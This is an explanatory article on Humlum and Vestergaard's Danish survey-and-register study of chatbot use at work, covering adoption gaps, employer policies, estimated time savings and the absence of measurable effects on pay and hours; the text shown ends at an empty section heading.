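# Emilie Vestergaard on chatbot use at work and its labor market effects in Denmark

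## Vestergaard, her work with Humlum, and the Danish data

Emilie Vestergaard is a labor economist at the University of Copenhagen. She studies how people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT at work, and whether it has changed their earnings, hours and jobs. Her coauthor on this research is Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to survey workers in eleven occupations in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and matched the answers to the respondents' official monthly records.

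Surveys of chatbot users usually include only what respondents report about themselves, while studies based on payroll records usually have to infer chatbot use from a person's job. The matching lets Humlum and Vestergaard observe chatbot use, pay and hours for the same worker. Through the end of 2024, they found a great deal of chatbot use and no measurable effect on pay or hours.

### Vestergaard's part in the research

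The University of Copenhagen's *PhD Students* page lists Vestergaard as a PhD fellow in the Department of Economics. According to her speaker profile for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024*, she specializes in labor economics and studies how new technologies affect the labor market, including the gender gap in ChatGPT use. She and Humlum also co-wrote, with nine others, *Omstilling på Arbejdsmarkedet* ("Change in the Labour Market"; Munch, Arnarson and colleagues, 2023), a Danish-language book on globalization, automation and education.

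Humlum is usually the public voice of the project. He presents the first survey in a Chicago Booth video and is the author quoted in the publisher RFBerlin's summary of the latest paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) state in a note to their journal article, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, that they contributed equally and that both designed the research, carried it out, analyzed the data and wrote the text. Vestergaard's position is therefore best taken from the joint papers, not from Humlum's remarks to the press.

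### Publication history

There are two lines of papers, one of which is about who uses ChatGPT and why. It began in May 2024 with Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, a discussion paper from IZA, a labor economics institute in Bonn. A shorter version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on December 30, 2024, under a title about unequal adoption. The May paper's main measure counts everyone who had ever used ChatGPT, at home or at work, while the PNAS article's counts only those who had used it for work. As a result, the gender gap is 20 percentage points in the May paper and 16 in the PNAS article, although both use the same survey.

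The other line of work is about pay, hours and employment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) is dated May 9, 2025 and came out as a working paper of the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute and as working paper 33777 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Humlum and Vestergaard finished a revision on March 13, 2026, which the ROCKWOOL Foundation's institute in Berlin, RFBerlin, published under a new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). The revision's first footnote identifies it as the same paper, and the NBER now also uses the new title.

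When Humlum and Vestergaard changed the title, they also shifted the emphasis from how small the economic effects were in the 2025 version to how work was being reorganized while pay and hours stayed level in the 2026 version. Some estimates differ between the two versions, so a figure cited from this work needs its year.

### The eleven occupations

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for occupations in which a chatbot could plausibly save time, since any effect on the labor market should show up there first. They started from a measure of exposure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed in *GPTs are GPTs* (*Science*, 2024). Exposure is an expert rating of how much a chatbot could speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses one. A task counts as directly exposed if ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for it, with no loss of quality.

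The tasks come from O*NET, an American database that lists the duties of each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues had rated them partly with human judges and partly by prompting a GPT model. For the first survey, Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the GPT ratings in finer detail, for about 30,000 job duties, and compared a random 100 of these ratings with their own. They then picked six representative tasks per occupation for the questionnaire and rated all 66 by hand, and their ratings matched the model's in every case.

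An occupation entered the study if it met three conditions:

- at least one of its tasks was exposed to ChatGPT;
- a well-defined set of codes in ISCO, the international classification of occupations, identified it in the records;
- it had enough workers for statistical analysis.

Eleven occupations met all three: teachers, journalists, office clerks, software developers, IT support specialists, accountants, financial advisors, customer support specialists, and professionals in law, marketing and human resources (HR). Together they make up 21 percent of Danish employment.

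Requiring only one exposed task is a lenient standard, and the conditions on coding and size may have excluded other occupations in which chatbots are just as useful. The results describe these eleven occupations, not the whole labor market. The ratings also reflect the abilities of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in late 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard kept the same list for the 2024 round, when respondents had better tools.

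### Exposure is not adoption

In these papers, adoption means a worker's self-reported use of a chatbot for work. It can differ widely from exposure, as it does among financial advisors. Of the 66 tasks in the first survey, the one that workers themselves considered most exposed is a financial advisor's task, analyzing clients' financial information to work out a strategy for their goals. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard report in the PNAS article that only 12 percent of financial advisors had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 65 percent of marketing professionals.

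The gap exists because financial advisors handle sensitive information and their employers often restricted ChatGPT. Among advisors who thought it could save them a lot of time, 82 percent faced some obstacle to using it, compared with 35 percent of software developers who thought the same.

A researcher who had only the exposure rating would count financial advisors as already using chatbots by 2023. If their employment then fell, the researcher might attribute it to AI, although hardly any of them were using it. Much of the research on AI and jobs relies on exposure because occupation codes are easier to get than data on use. The Danish survey measured use directly, and from 2024 it also covered what employers were doing about it.

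### From invitation to linked record

Every Dane has a digital mailbox, which Statistics Denmark can use to send survey invitations. The office also has each worker's occupation code, so Vestergaard and Humlum could target workers in the eleven occupations. They sent up to three reminders, two by e-mail and one by text message.

Humlum and Vestergaard drew the sample by workplace. Their March 2026 appendix describes the procedure for the 2024 round. Splitting the 115,000 invitations equally among the eleven occupations would have given each about 10,450. Some of the occupations employ fewer people than that in Denmark, so Humlum and Vestergaard invited everyone in them and spread the remaining invitations over the others. Within an occupation, they picked workplaces at random and invited all the relevant workers there. For the largest 2.5 percent of workplaces, they drew individuals instead,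 so that a few big employers would not dominate the sample.

Inviting whole groups of colleagues makes it easier to compare workplaces and to check what people report about their employer. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers, not managers, whether the employer encouraged chatbot use, and a worker may not know the policy. Colleagues' answers were closely correlated.

The 2023 questionnaire covered only ChatGPT. It included an experiment that showed a random group of respondents expert ratings of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own tasks. A follow-up two weeks later tested whether the information had made any difference. The 2024 questionnaire covered all AI chatbots, including companies' own versions, and added questions on employer policies, training and new job tasks. A rise in reported use between the rounds therefore partly reflects the broader question.

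Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to its registers through de-identified social security numbers. The main register, which the tax authorities compile, has monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job in Denmark since 2008. Other registers supply age, gender and wealth. In the March 2026 version, the labor market records run through December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Company accounts were available only up to 2022, so Vestergaard and Humlum study pay, hours and employment, but not whether adopting firms sold more or became more productive.

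### Who was invited and who answered

The papers give several sample sizes, and it is easy to mix them up. The abstract of the May 2024 paper refers to "surveying 100,000 workers", but that is the number of people invited. The PNAS article rests on about 18,000 complete answers. The March 2026 version puts the invitations at 115,000 per round and the complete answers at about 25,000 per round. Its appendix has the full counts:

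| | 2023, main survey | 2023, follow-up only | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 100,000 | 15,000 | 115,000 |
| Responded | 29,067 | 4,094 | 30,411 |
| Still in one of the eleven occupations | 25,121 | 3,504 | 26,925 |
| Completed the questionnaire | 18,109 | 2,561 | 25,241 |
| Linked to the registers | 17,907 | 2,559 | 24,796 |

The difference between 100,000 and 115,000 comes from 15,000 people in 2023 who received only the follow-up questionnaire. The figure of 25,000 complete answers is right for 2024, but the table's total for 2023 is 20,670, even with the follow-up group included. The number 25,000 is close to the count of main-survey respondents who were still in a relevant occupation in 2023, but more than a quarter of them did not finish the survey. Most of the results on pay and employment use the 2024 round, so the discrepancy has little effect on them.

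The number of respondents varied widely by occupation. In 2024, office clerks and teachers, going by their registered occupation, made up 12,928 of the 26,925 eligible respondents, or 48 percent, compared with 30 percent in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard explain that a small difference in the 2023 sampling changed the weight of each occupation, and they compare workers within occupations to keep this from affecting their results. The 2024 respondents included only 325 journalists and 631 customer support specialists, so findings for those occupations alone are much less certain.

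### Are the respondents typical?

About one in five people invited in 2024 completed the survey. That rate is ordinary for Danish surveys of this type, but the results could be biased if, for example, people who like chatbots were more likely to respond.

The registers cover both people who answered and people who did not, so respondents can be compared directly with the full population of the eleven occupations. The 2024 respondents had the same share of women as that population and nearly the same earnings, but they were about three years older on average (46 against 43) and had a year more experience. The 2023 respondents were older by a similar margin. In the 2023 survey, each additional year of age was associated with a 0.7 percentage point lower chance of having used ChatGPT for work, so the age difference alone would make measured adoption about two points too low. When Humlum and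 Vestergaard reweighted that survey to match the population, their findings held.

Register data cannot show whether respondents are unusually interested in technology. To test for this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomized the prize for taking part at 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 kroner (roughly 130 to 1,300 euros). A larger prize should draw in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. If these people used chatbots much more or much less than the eager participants, average use would differ between the prize groups.

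Chatbot use hardly varied with the size of the prize offered for completing the survey. In 2023 Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant difference between the prize groups. In 2024 use for work was about two percentage points lower in the groups with the two largest prizes, and a joint test across the four groups gave a p-value of 0.02, so the people who answer most readily may be slightly more likely to use chatbots. Going from the smallest prize to the largest raised the completion rate only from 16 to 20 percent in 2023 and from 20 to 23 percent in 2024. The test is therefore informative about people whom a bigger prize can persuade, but much less so about the large majority who did not respond at any prize level.

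Humlum and Vestergaard also compared survey responses with the registers, and the two sources agree on occupation for 87 percent of respondents. Agreement is 100 percent for teachers and 69 percent for marketing professionals in 2024. They suspect the registers more than the respondents, because firms often fail to update the occupation code when an employee changes roles internally. The data on chatbot use are self-reported, and no comparable check exists for them.

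### Denmark as a setting

In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard call Denmark an "ideal setting" for this research, partly because the digital mailbox and the registers allow work that would be very hard to do in most countries. That is a good reason to study Denmark, but it has no bearing on whether the results apply elsewhere.

Humlum and Vestergaard point to similarities between Denmark and the United States. Workers in the two countries took up generative AI at comparable rates. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people at low cost, so a firm that needed fewer workers because of AI could cut staff quickly. Most workers in the eleven occupations also negotiate with their employer every year, so their pay can adjust.

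These arguments are stronger for employment than for pay. Denmark and the United States both have low dismissal costs, but wages can still be set differently in the two countries. Because pay is negotiated annually, a typical worker had only about two negotiations between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of the records, and the first came when many employers were still restricting the tool. Similar rates of use among workers also do not establish that American firms have reorganized work in the same way, although the authors note that a 2026 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found much the same types of company adopting AI. They claim only that the insights "may extend to other advanced economies".

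## Who uses chatbots, and what changes in their work

By late 2023, a year after ChatGPT launched, 41 percent of workers in the eleven occupations had used it for work. Use was most common among marketing professionals and least common among financial advisors. Humlum and Vestergaard report in the PNAS article that only 29 percent had used it for work in the past two weeks, and only 21 percent had ever used it for a core task, meaning one the worker rated as very or extremely important to the job.

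Use had risen by the late 2024 survey, when 49 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT for work and about 60 percent had used some chatbot for work. The real growth was probably a little faster, because the second sample contained a larger share of teachers and office clerks, both in the lower half of the 2023 ranking.

### Age, pay and gender in the 2023 survey

Users were younger than non-users and newer to their occupation. Among workers of the same age, gender, pay and wealth, those with ten more years of experience were six percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work.

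ChatGPT users already earned slightly more than other workers in 2022, before most of them could have used it, although earlier experiments had suggested that generative AI might narrow gaps between workers because it helps inexperienced workers most. With the other characteristics held constant, a worker with twice the pay was about six percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT for work. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as a sign that more able workers took it up first, but their other measures of ability give that reading little support, since use for work was unrelated to years of schooling or high school grades.

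Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap narrowed to 14 points after controls for age, experience, pay and wealth, and to 12 points between women and men who also had the same workplace and a similar mix of tasks.

The often-quoted 20-point gap is for any use, not use at work. In the July 2024 version of *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard report gaps of 18 points for any use, 14 for work use and 4 for a paid subscription, all with the same controls. Because only 6 percent of workers had a subscription, the subscription gap is the largest of the three in relative terms.

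Women thought ChatGPT was about as useful as men did, estimating that it could halve an average colleague's working time in 37 percent of tasks, against men's 38 percent. Women were less sure of their answers, but this accounts for little of the gap in use. Women more often said they needed training, while men more often mentioned employer restrictions and confidential data. But in the May 2024 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that more men than women signed up for a free information sheet on using ChatGPT in their own tasks (60 against 51 percent in the control group), so offering introductory material to everyone would probably not close the gap.

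### The information experiment

Many workers expected ChatGPT to save them time but did not plan to use it. Among those who thought it could halve the time they spent on a task, only 23 percent intended to use it for that task within two weeks. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked the others why not, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9 percent feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology.

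The main barrier depended on the occupation. According to the May 2024 paper, 64 percent of the teachers in this position mentioned training and 6 percent mentioned restrictions, while 38 percent of the financial advisors mentioned training and 55 percent mentioned restrictions.

Another possible explanation is that workers were too unsure of the benefits to bother. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this with the experiment in the 2023 survey:

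1. All respondents judged, for six tasks in their occupation, whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs.
2. A random group then saw their answers next to the expert ratings, with a sentence or two explaining each rating. The control group saw only a summary of their own answers.
3. Everyone reported how much time ChatGPT could save them personally, and whether they intended to use it in the next two weeks.
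4. A follow-up survey two weeks later asked what they now believed and whether they had used it.

The ratings were good news for some workers and bad news for others, so average use need not have changed even if the information worked. The analysis therefore takes account of where each worker started:

Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(T × D) + ε

Here Y is a later belief or behavior, T is 1 for workers who saw the ratings, and D is the worker's initial deviation from the experts, which is positive if the worker was more optimistic. If the ratings move workers toward the experts, β₃ is negative.

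The estimate of β₃ for beliefs was −0.149, so the ratings closed about 15 percent of the gap between workers and experts. More than half of this shift remained two weeks later. The ratings did not detectably change whether workers used ChatGPT in the two weeks after the survey (the estimate of β₃ was 0.010, with a standard error of 0.037). Women's beliefs initially moved by 22 percent of the gap and men's by 9 percent, but this difference had disappeared after two weeks, and women's use had not detectably changed either.

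The result fits what workers said about training and restrictions, since giving people better information doesn't train them or lift restrictions. In the PNAS article, Humlum and Vestergaard go further, saying the experiment confirms that "these or other frictions" were causing people to forgo the gains. The experiment cannot establish that, because only 4,051 people were in the follow-up analysis and their beliefs changed only slightly. Judging by how use varied with initial beliefs in the control group, a change of that size would have moved use by about a third of the standard error, too little for the experiment to detect.

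The experiment also did not vary the barriers themselves. That would have required offering training to a random group of workers, or lifting restrictions at random workplaces. It is unclear what workers mean by "needing training". In the July 2024 version, Humlum and Vestergaard note that 51 percent of workers without employer restrictions gave this reason, compared with 22 percent of those with restrictions, so it seems to be a personal need and not a course that employers demand. Some workers may be reluctant to try something new. ChatGPT takes little technical skill to start using, and although 55 percent of the control group signed up for the information sheet, only 18 percent opened it.

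### What employers were doing by late 2024

A year later, employers had become much more active. They encouraged 43 percent of workers to use chatbots, allowed another 21 percent to use them and prohibited 6 percent from doing so. The rest had no policy or did not know of one. Of the workers who were encouraged, 61 percent had an enterprise chatbot (one provided by the employer) and 39 percent had received training.

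In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate chatbot use for a typical worker under each combination of three initiatives (encouragement, training and an enterprise chatbot). With none of them, 41 percent had ever used a chatbot for work and 7 percent did so daily. With all three, the figures were 93 and 28 percent. The share who had ever used one was 76 percent with encouragement alone, 69 percent with training alone and 57 percent with an enterprise chatbot alone. Encouragement stands out more for daily use, which was 11 percentage points higher with encouragement alone than with no initiative. With training or an enterprise chatbot alone, daily use differed by two points or less.

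The May 2025 version instead gives 47 percent for workers who were not encouraged to use chatbots and 83 percent for those who were. The first group includes people who had training or an enterprise chatbot.

The gender gap was also smaller where employers encouraged use. Humlum and Vestergaard report in the May 2025 version that women were 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it, and 5 points less likely where they did. Where employers provided training, the gap was 3.6 points. Some narrowing is expected once more than 80 percent of workers have used a chatbot at least once, because there is less room for a difference. Training was associated with smaller gaps at every frequency of use, but encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use.

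### Why these are associations

Employers chose their own policies, so we cannot conclude from the figures that encouraging chatbots would raise use from 41 to 76 percent at a workplace that had not encouraged them. A firm may encourage chatbots because they suit its work. Employees who already use one may be more likely to take a course or remember the policy.

Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparisons descriptive and check several of these possibilities. The results hold when they control for the firm's age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed task mix. They also hold when colleagues' reports of the policy replace the worker's own, which reduces the problem that enthusiasts may notice or receive more encouragement. Observable firm characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. That makes it less likely that firms that encourage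 chatbot use are a different kind of firm, but the registers would not show a motivated manager or an unusually suitable workflow.

Selection also affects the benefits that users report. The appendix to the March 2026 version uses a Roy model, a standard economic model in which people choose based on what they stand to gain. A worker adopts a chatbot if the benefit is at least as large as the cost of starting. Suppose one employee saves 60 minutes a day with a chatbot, and a colleague who would save 10 minutes doesn't use one. If the employer makes it easier to start and the colleague adopts one too, average savings among users fall from 60 to 35 minutes, although nobody is worse off.

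An initiative that brings in many new users should therefore lower the average benefit. Yet users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported larger benefits, including in time, quality and creativity. In the model, this means that encouragement increased how much individual users benefited, by more than the observed difference shows. This conclusion rests on the assumption that potential gains were initially similar at firms that encouraged use and firms that did not.

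Training on its own was associated with lower reported benefits. Under the model, this could be because the courses drew in people with less to gain or because they made the tool less useful to each person. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that many courses were meant to prevent misuse, and they found that trained workers more often reported new tasks in ethics and compliance.

### How the 2.8 percent is calculated

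In the May 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their work hours, or about 13 minutes of an eight-hour day. They count anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work as a user, even if only a few times. If non-users saved nothing, the average for all respondents would be roughly 1.7 percent.

Nobody in the survey was asked for this percentage. It combines two answers, how often people use a chatbot and how much time they save on a day when they do. Humlum and Vestergaard converted the answer categories into numbers:

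- **Frequency:** daily use counts as every workday, weekly use as one workday in 5, monthly use as one in about 22, and use "a few times" as one in 65.
- **Time saved:** up to 15 minutes counts as 7.5 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes as 37.5, and more than an hour as 90.

They then multiplied the two for each worker and took averages. The results for some of the groups were:

| Users | Time saved on a day of use | Workdays with use | Share of all work hours saved |
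|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, encouraged | 10.9% | 51.5% | 6.8% |
| Marketing, not encouraged | 8.7% | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Office clerks, encouraged | 6.5% | 30.9% | 2.9% |
| Teachers, encouraged | 4.9% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Teachers, not encouraged | 4.4% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The last column is slightly more than the product of the other two, because people who use chatbots more often also tend to save more each time. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two quantities. For marketing professionals with encouragement, 10.9 percent of 51.5 percent is 5.6 percent, and the covariance adds 1.2 percentage points.

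These marketing professionals saved more time than teachers without encouragement mostly because they used chatbots more often. They used one on nearly six times as many days and saved about two and a half times as much time per day of use. Occupation also mattered more than encouragement here, since marketing professionals without encouragement still saved far more time than teachers with it.

The survey's coarse categories can make the estimate too low. Someone who uses a chatbot three days a week has to count as either a weekly or a daily user, and someone who saves three hours a day counts as saving 90 minutes. Self-reports may make the estimate too high, and the survey has no independent measure of how long tasks took. Humlum and Vestergaard cite work by Edelman, Ngwe and Peng (2023) in which users of Microsoft Copilot may have overstated their savings, and they conclude that 2.8 percent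 is an upper bound on the true gain. But errors are possible in both directions, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough estimate.

### Why experiments find much larger gains

Controlled experiments in some of the same occupations found much larger effects. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) estimated that an AI assistant raised customer support agents' productivity by 15 percent, and Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 37 percent.

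Some of the gap arises because an experiment usually measures the time saved on a task that suits the tool, whereas the survey covers the whole working week. If a chatbot saves 37 percent of the time on writing, and writing takes up a tenth of the week, the saving is 3.7 percent of work hours. The typical Danish user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth workday. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that even on those days, people spent 5 to 6 percent of their hours actively using it and saved 6 to 7 percent.

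The choice of occupations matters too. Experimenters have concentrated on customer support, writing and programming, and the Danish survey also found larger time savings in such jobs. Teachers, accountants and financial advisors saved about half as much time. Participants in an experiment also get a working tool and a clear use for it, which many employees did not have. Software developers and marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbot use came closest to those conditions, but they still saved only about 7 percent of their work hours.

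The gap between the experiments and the survey is harder to explain because the survey covers people who chose to use the tool, and they should, if anything, gain more than average. Experiments measure the effect on everyone who gets the tool, including people who would never have chosen it.

### Other surveys

The closest outside estimate of time savings comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), whose nationally representative American survey found that users saved 5.4 percent of their work hours. That is nearly twice the Danish figure, though far below the savings found in experiments. The choice of occupations does not readily explain the difference, since the American survey covers the whole workforce, whereas the Danish one covers only occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the American results are not split by occupation or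 employer policy, which rules out a closer comparison. Both estimates rely on users' own reports of the time they saved.

The surveys agree more closely on adoption. Danish and American workers use chatbots at similar rates, and *Firm Data on AI*, a four-country survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), found widespread use of generative AI. That fits the Danish finding that most employers in the exposed occupations had accepted chatbots by late 2024. In an older survey, Bonney and colleagues (2024) found that only 5.4 percent of American firms reported using AI in February 2024. They covered all industries and surveyed firms rather than workers, so they would have missed people using ChatGPT on their own initiative.

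The Danish figures on time savings date from November 2024 and cover chatbots that a person has to prompt, so they are a poor guide to how much time would be saved by systems that carry out longer tasks on their own.

### New tasks, including for people who do not use chatbots

In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 percent of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other job tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure time. About 8 percent of users at workplaces without any initiative took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with roughly 17 percent at workplaces with active initiatives.

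Respondents described these tasks in their own words, and Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the answers into categories. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing something with a chatbot, such as marketing copy or ideas. Around 35 percent involved reviewing AI output for mistakes or making sure that its use followed legal and ethical rules. About a quarter involved integrating chatbots into workplace operations. For example, software developers fine-tuned coding assistants, and legal professionals wrote policies for their organizations.

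Of the three employer initiatives, training had the strongest link with new tasks. Training may prepare workers for new tasks, but employers may also train workers because those workers have just been given new tasks. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

About 4 percent of people who had never used a chatbot for work also reported extra work because of AI. Among teachers in this group, the share was 10 percent. Most of their extra work consisted of monitoring and responding to students' use of AI, including detecting AI-written homework. These teachers took on more work without saving any time themselves. The 2.8 percent figure measures the time that users save, without subtracting the hours that users and non-users spend on work created by chatbots.

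## Why the pay and hours of chatbot users did not measurably change

Workers who save time with a chatbot might earn more because they get more done, or they might work fewer hours. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for both effects in official records using difference-in-differences. They compared changes in pay and hours among chatbot users with changes among similar people who did not use chatbots.

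Suppose that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, a group of future users earns 42,000 kroner a month and a similar group of non-users earns 40,000. Two years later the users earn 44,100 and the non-users 42,000. The users earn 5 percent more at both dates, though someone who saw only the later figures might credit the chatbot with the gap. Pay rose by 5 percent in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero. If the users' pay had risen by 7 percent, the estimate would be 2 percent.

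The method assumes that, without chatbots, pay would have grown at the same rate in both groups. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' pay grew at the same rate before chatbots launched.

### Users already earned more before ChatGPT

In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with people who had never used a chatbot for work and whose employers did not encourage them to. Among workers with the same occupation, age, gender and experience, users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than this group, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, and neither changed measurably afterwards. Hourly wages, recorded hours and the chance of being employed did not measurably change either.

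Economists had a similar debate about office computers. Krueger (1993) found that American workers who used a computer earned considerably more than those who did not. DiNardo and Pischke (1997) replied that German workers who used pencils had a similar pay advantage, which suggested that better-paid people simply got the desk jobs.

Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so it makes sense that their hours did not measurably change. The employment result is limited evidence about job losses, because everyone in the 2024 survey had a job in one of the eleven occupations when Statistics Denmark drew the sample in June 2024. The survey therefore excluded any chatbot user who had been laid off and left these occupations before then.

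### What changed between the two versions

The often-quoted limits of 1 and 2 percent come from different versions of the paper:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Comparison group | All non-users | Non-users without employer encouragement |
| Estimates after the launch | One average | Separate averages for 2023 and 2024 |
| Average effects ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
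| Effects in any one month ruled out | Above 2% | Above 3% |

The 2026 estimates were still centered on zero but were less precise, so the higher limit doesn't mean that an effect had started to appear. A smaller comparison group and separate estimates for each year would both tend to widen the confidence intervals. The new comparison group does, however, contain fewer people whose own jobs might have changed because their employer was promoting chatbots.

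### Heavy users, early adopters and single occupations

An average over everyone who has ever used a chatbot could hide gains among the heaviest users. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore repeated the comparison for daily users, people who had already adopted ChatGPT by the 2023 survey, and those who saved more than an hour on days they used a chatbot. They also looked at users who reported better or more creative work, users with new AI-related tasks, and users whose employers provided all three of encouragement, training and an enterprise chatbot. None of these groups had a detectable change in pay.

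The early adopters are a useful check because the survey did not record when people started using chatbots. The main analysis treats every user as having started in November 2022, even someone who first tried a chatbot in the autumn of 2024, and this dilutes any effect.

No single occupation showed a significant effect either, but these estimates are much less precise. In the May 2025 version, they generally rule out only effects above 6 percent. The headline of the *Fortune* article *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’* (Ivanova, 2025) continues with "in any occupation". That is accurate, but a 4 percent raise for, say, customer support specialists could easily have gone undetected.

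The estimates are rough because pay changes vary widely between people. Even among similar workers, the standard deviation of pay changes between November 2022 and December 2024 was about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point when comparing two groups of 7,000 workers and nearly 5 points when comparing two groups of 300.

### Could a gradual effect disappear into the trend?

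Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' pay before ChatGPT. If this had simply continued, a basic before-and-after comparison would have credited chatbots with a gain they did not cause. The averages in the table therefore allow for a separate trend among users. In simplified form, the 2026 version fits the pay gap between users and non-users in month *t* as:

gap = a + λt + β₂₀₂₃ + β₂₀₂₄

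Here λ is the monthly trend in the gap, and each β measures how far the gap departs from that trend in a particular year. λ is estimated from the whole period, including the months after the launch, so if chatbots raised pay a little more each month, part of that rise would count as trend.

Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge in a footnote about moves between occupations that the trend absorbs part of the effect, which makes the average estimates smaller than the month-by-month estimates for the end of 2024. They use the same equation for pay, so the same problem applies.

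A simple calculation shows how much this could matter, assuming that the data start in January 2021, as the charts do, and that the gap was flat before the launch. If chatbots then raised users' pay in equal monthly steps, reaching 2 percent in December 2024, the true effect would average about 1.6 percent over 2024, but the 2026 equation would give about 1 percent. The May 2025 version can understate a growing effect by much more because it uses a single average for the whole period after the launch. For an effect that grew steadily to 2 percent by June 2024, it would give less than 0.1 percent.

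The 1 percent limit from 2025 is good evidence against a sudden jump in pay but very weak evidence against a slow rise. The month-by-month estimates are better for detecting a slow rise because they do not remove any trend. They rule out gains above 2 percent in the 2025 version and above 3 percent in the 2026 version. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no break in the trend after the launch. A gain could still be hidden if users' pay would otherwise have started to grow more slowly than other people's, for reasons unrelated to AI.

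### The check based on employer policy

Workers choose whether to use a chatbot, and the choice may depend on how their career is going. Someone going through a personal or professional setback may not have the energy to learn a new tool, and someone who expects to be promoted anyway may see no need to. In either case, users and non-users would differ for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

To get around this, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared all workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with all other workers, whether or not they used a chatbot. Encouraged workers were 36 percentage points more likely to use one. If using a chatbot raised pay, the encouraged group's pay should have risen relative to the other group's after November 2022, but it did not.

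This check is less sensitive than the main comparison. If chatbots raised each user's pay by 2 percent, a 36-point difference in use would produce a pay difference of only about 0.7 percent between the two groups. The check is also valid only if encouragement affects pay solely through chatbot use, but a firm that encourages chatbots may be growing faster or paying more generously for other reasons. "Quasi-experimental variation" is therefore a strong term for these policies in the May 2025 abstract.

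### How much of the saved time reaches pay

The May 2025 version also estimates pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker as higher pay. The estimate comes from survey answers, not pay records. The 2024 questionnaire asked, "Have AI chatbots affected your labor earnings?" and, if so, by how much. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the answers with the time each person reported saving. People who reported saving more time also reported slightly larger pay gains, equal to about 3 percent of the extra time saved where employers did not encourage chatbots and 7 percent where they did.

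Applied to the average time saving of 2.8 percent, these shares imply very small raises:

- At 3 percent pass-through, pay rises by 0.03 × 2.8 = 0.08 percent.
- At 7 percent pass-through, pay rises by 0.07 × 2.8 = 0.20 percent.
- At full pass-through, pay rises by 2.8 percent.

For someone earning 40,000 kroner a month, the first two come to about 34 and 78 kroner, raises too small for the study to detect. Full pass-through would exceed the limits on the average effect in both versions, but it falls just within the 2026 version's 3 percent limit on single months.

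Taking the limits at face value, the 2025 version rules out pass-through above about 36 percent and the 2026 version above about 71 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Balke and Lamadon (2022), who estimated from Swedish records that 26 percent of a change in an individual worker's productivity reaches pay. With a 2.8 percent time saving, that would be a raise of 0.7 percent, which neither version could have distinguished from zero. The pay records therefore rule out a large average pay gain for chatbot users, but they are compatible with workers getting a normal share of a small productivity gain.

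Humlum and Vestergaard warn in a footnote that they lack the statistical power to detect pass-through of 3 to 7 percent in the pay records, and that readers should treat the precise rates with caution. The survey method may also understate pass-through, because people can only guess how much time they save, and random errors in those guesses weaken the measured link with pay. The main text of the March 2026 version no longer gives a pass-through rate.

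Some reporters mistook the pass-through rate for a raise. Rowe (2025), in *Study*, an article for the technology site Tech.co, wrote that employees "saw between 3% and 7% increases in pay thanks to chatbot use". Those figures are about 36 times too high and contradict the article's headline that chatbots had no significant impact on pay. The Decoder, a German AI news site, correctly reported that 3 to 7 percent of the time saved shows up as higher wages.

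### What workers say about their own pay

In the 2024 survey, 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. According to the March 2026 version, users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported an average effect of 0.19 percent, and other users reported 0.05 percent. Software developers whose employers encouraged use reported the highest figure, 0.47 percent.

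These answers are good evidence against large effects, since people would probably notice a 10 percent raise that came from using ChatGPT. They are weak evidence against small effects, because an employee who gets a 3 percent raise in an annual negotiation can't tell whether it would have been 2.8 percent without the chatbot.

### Why so little might reach pay

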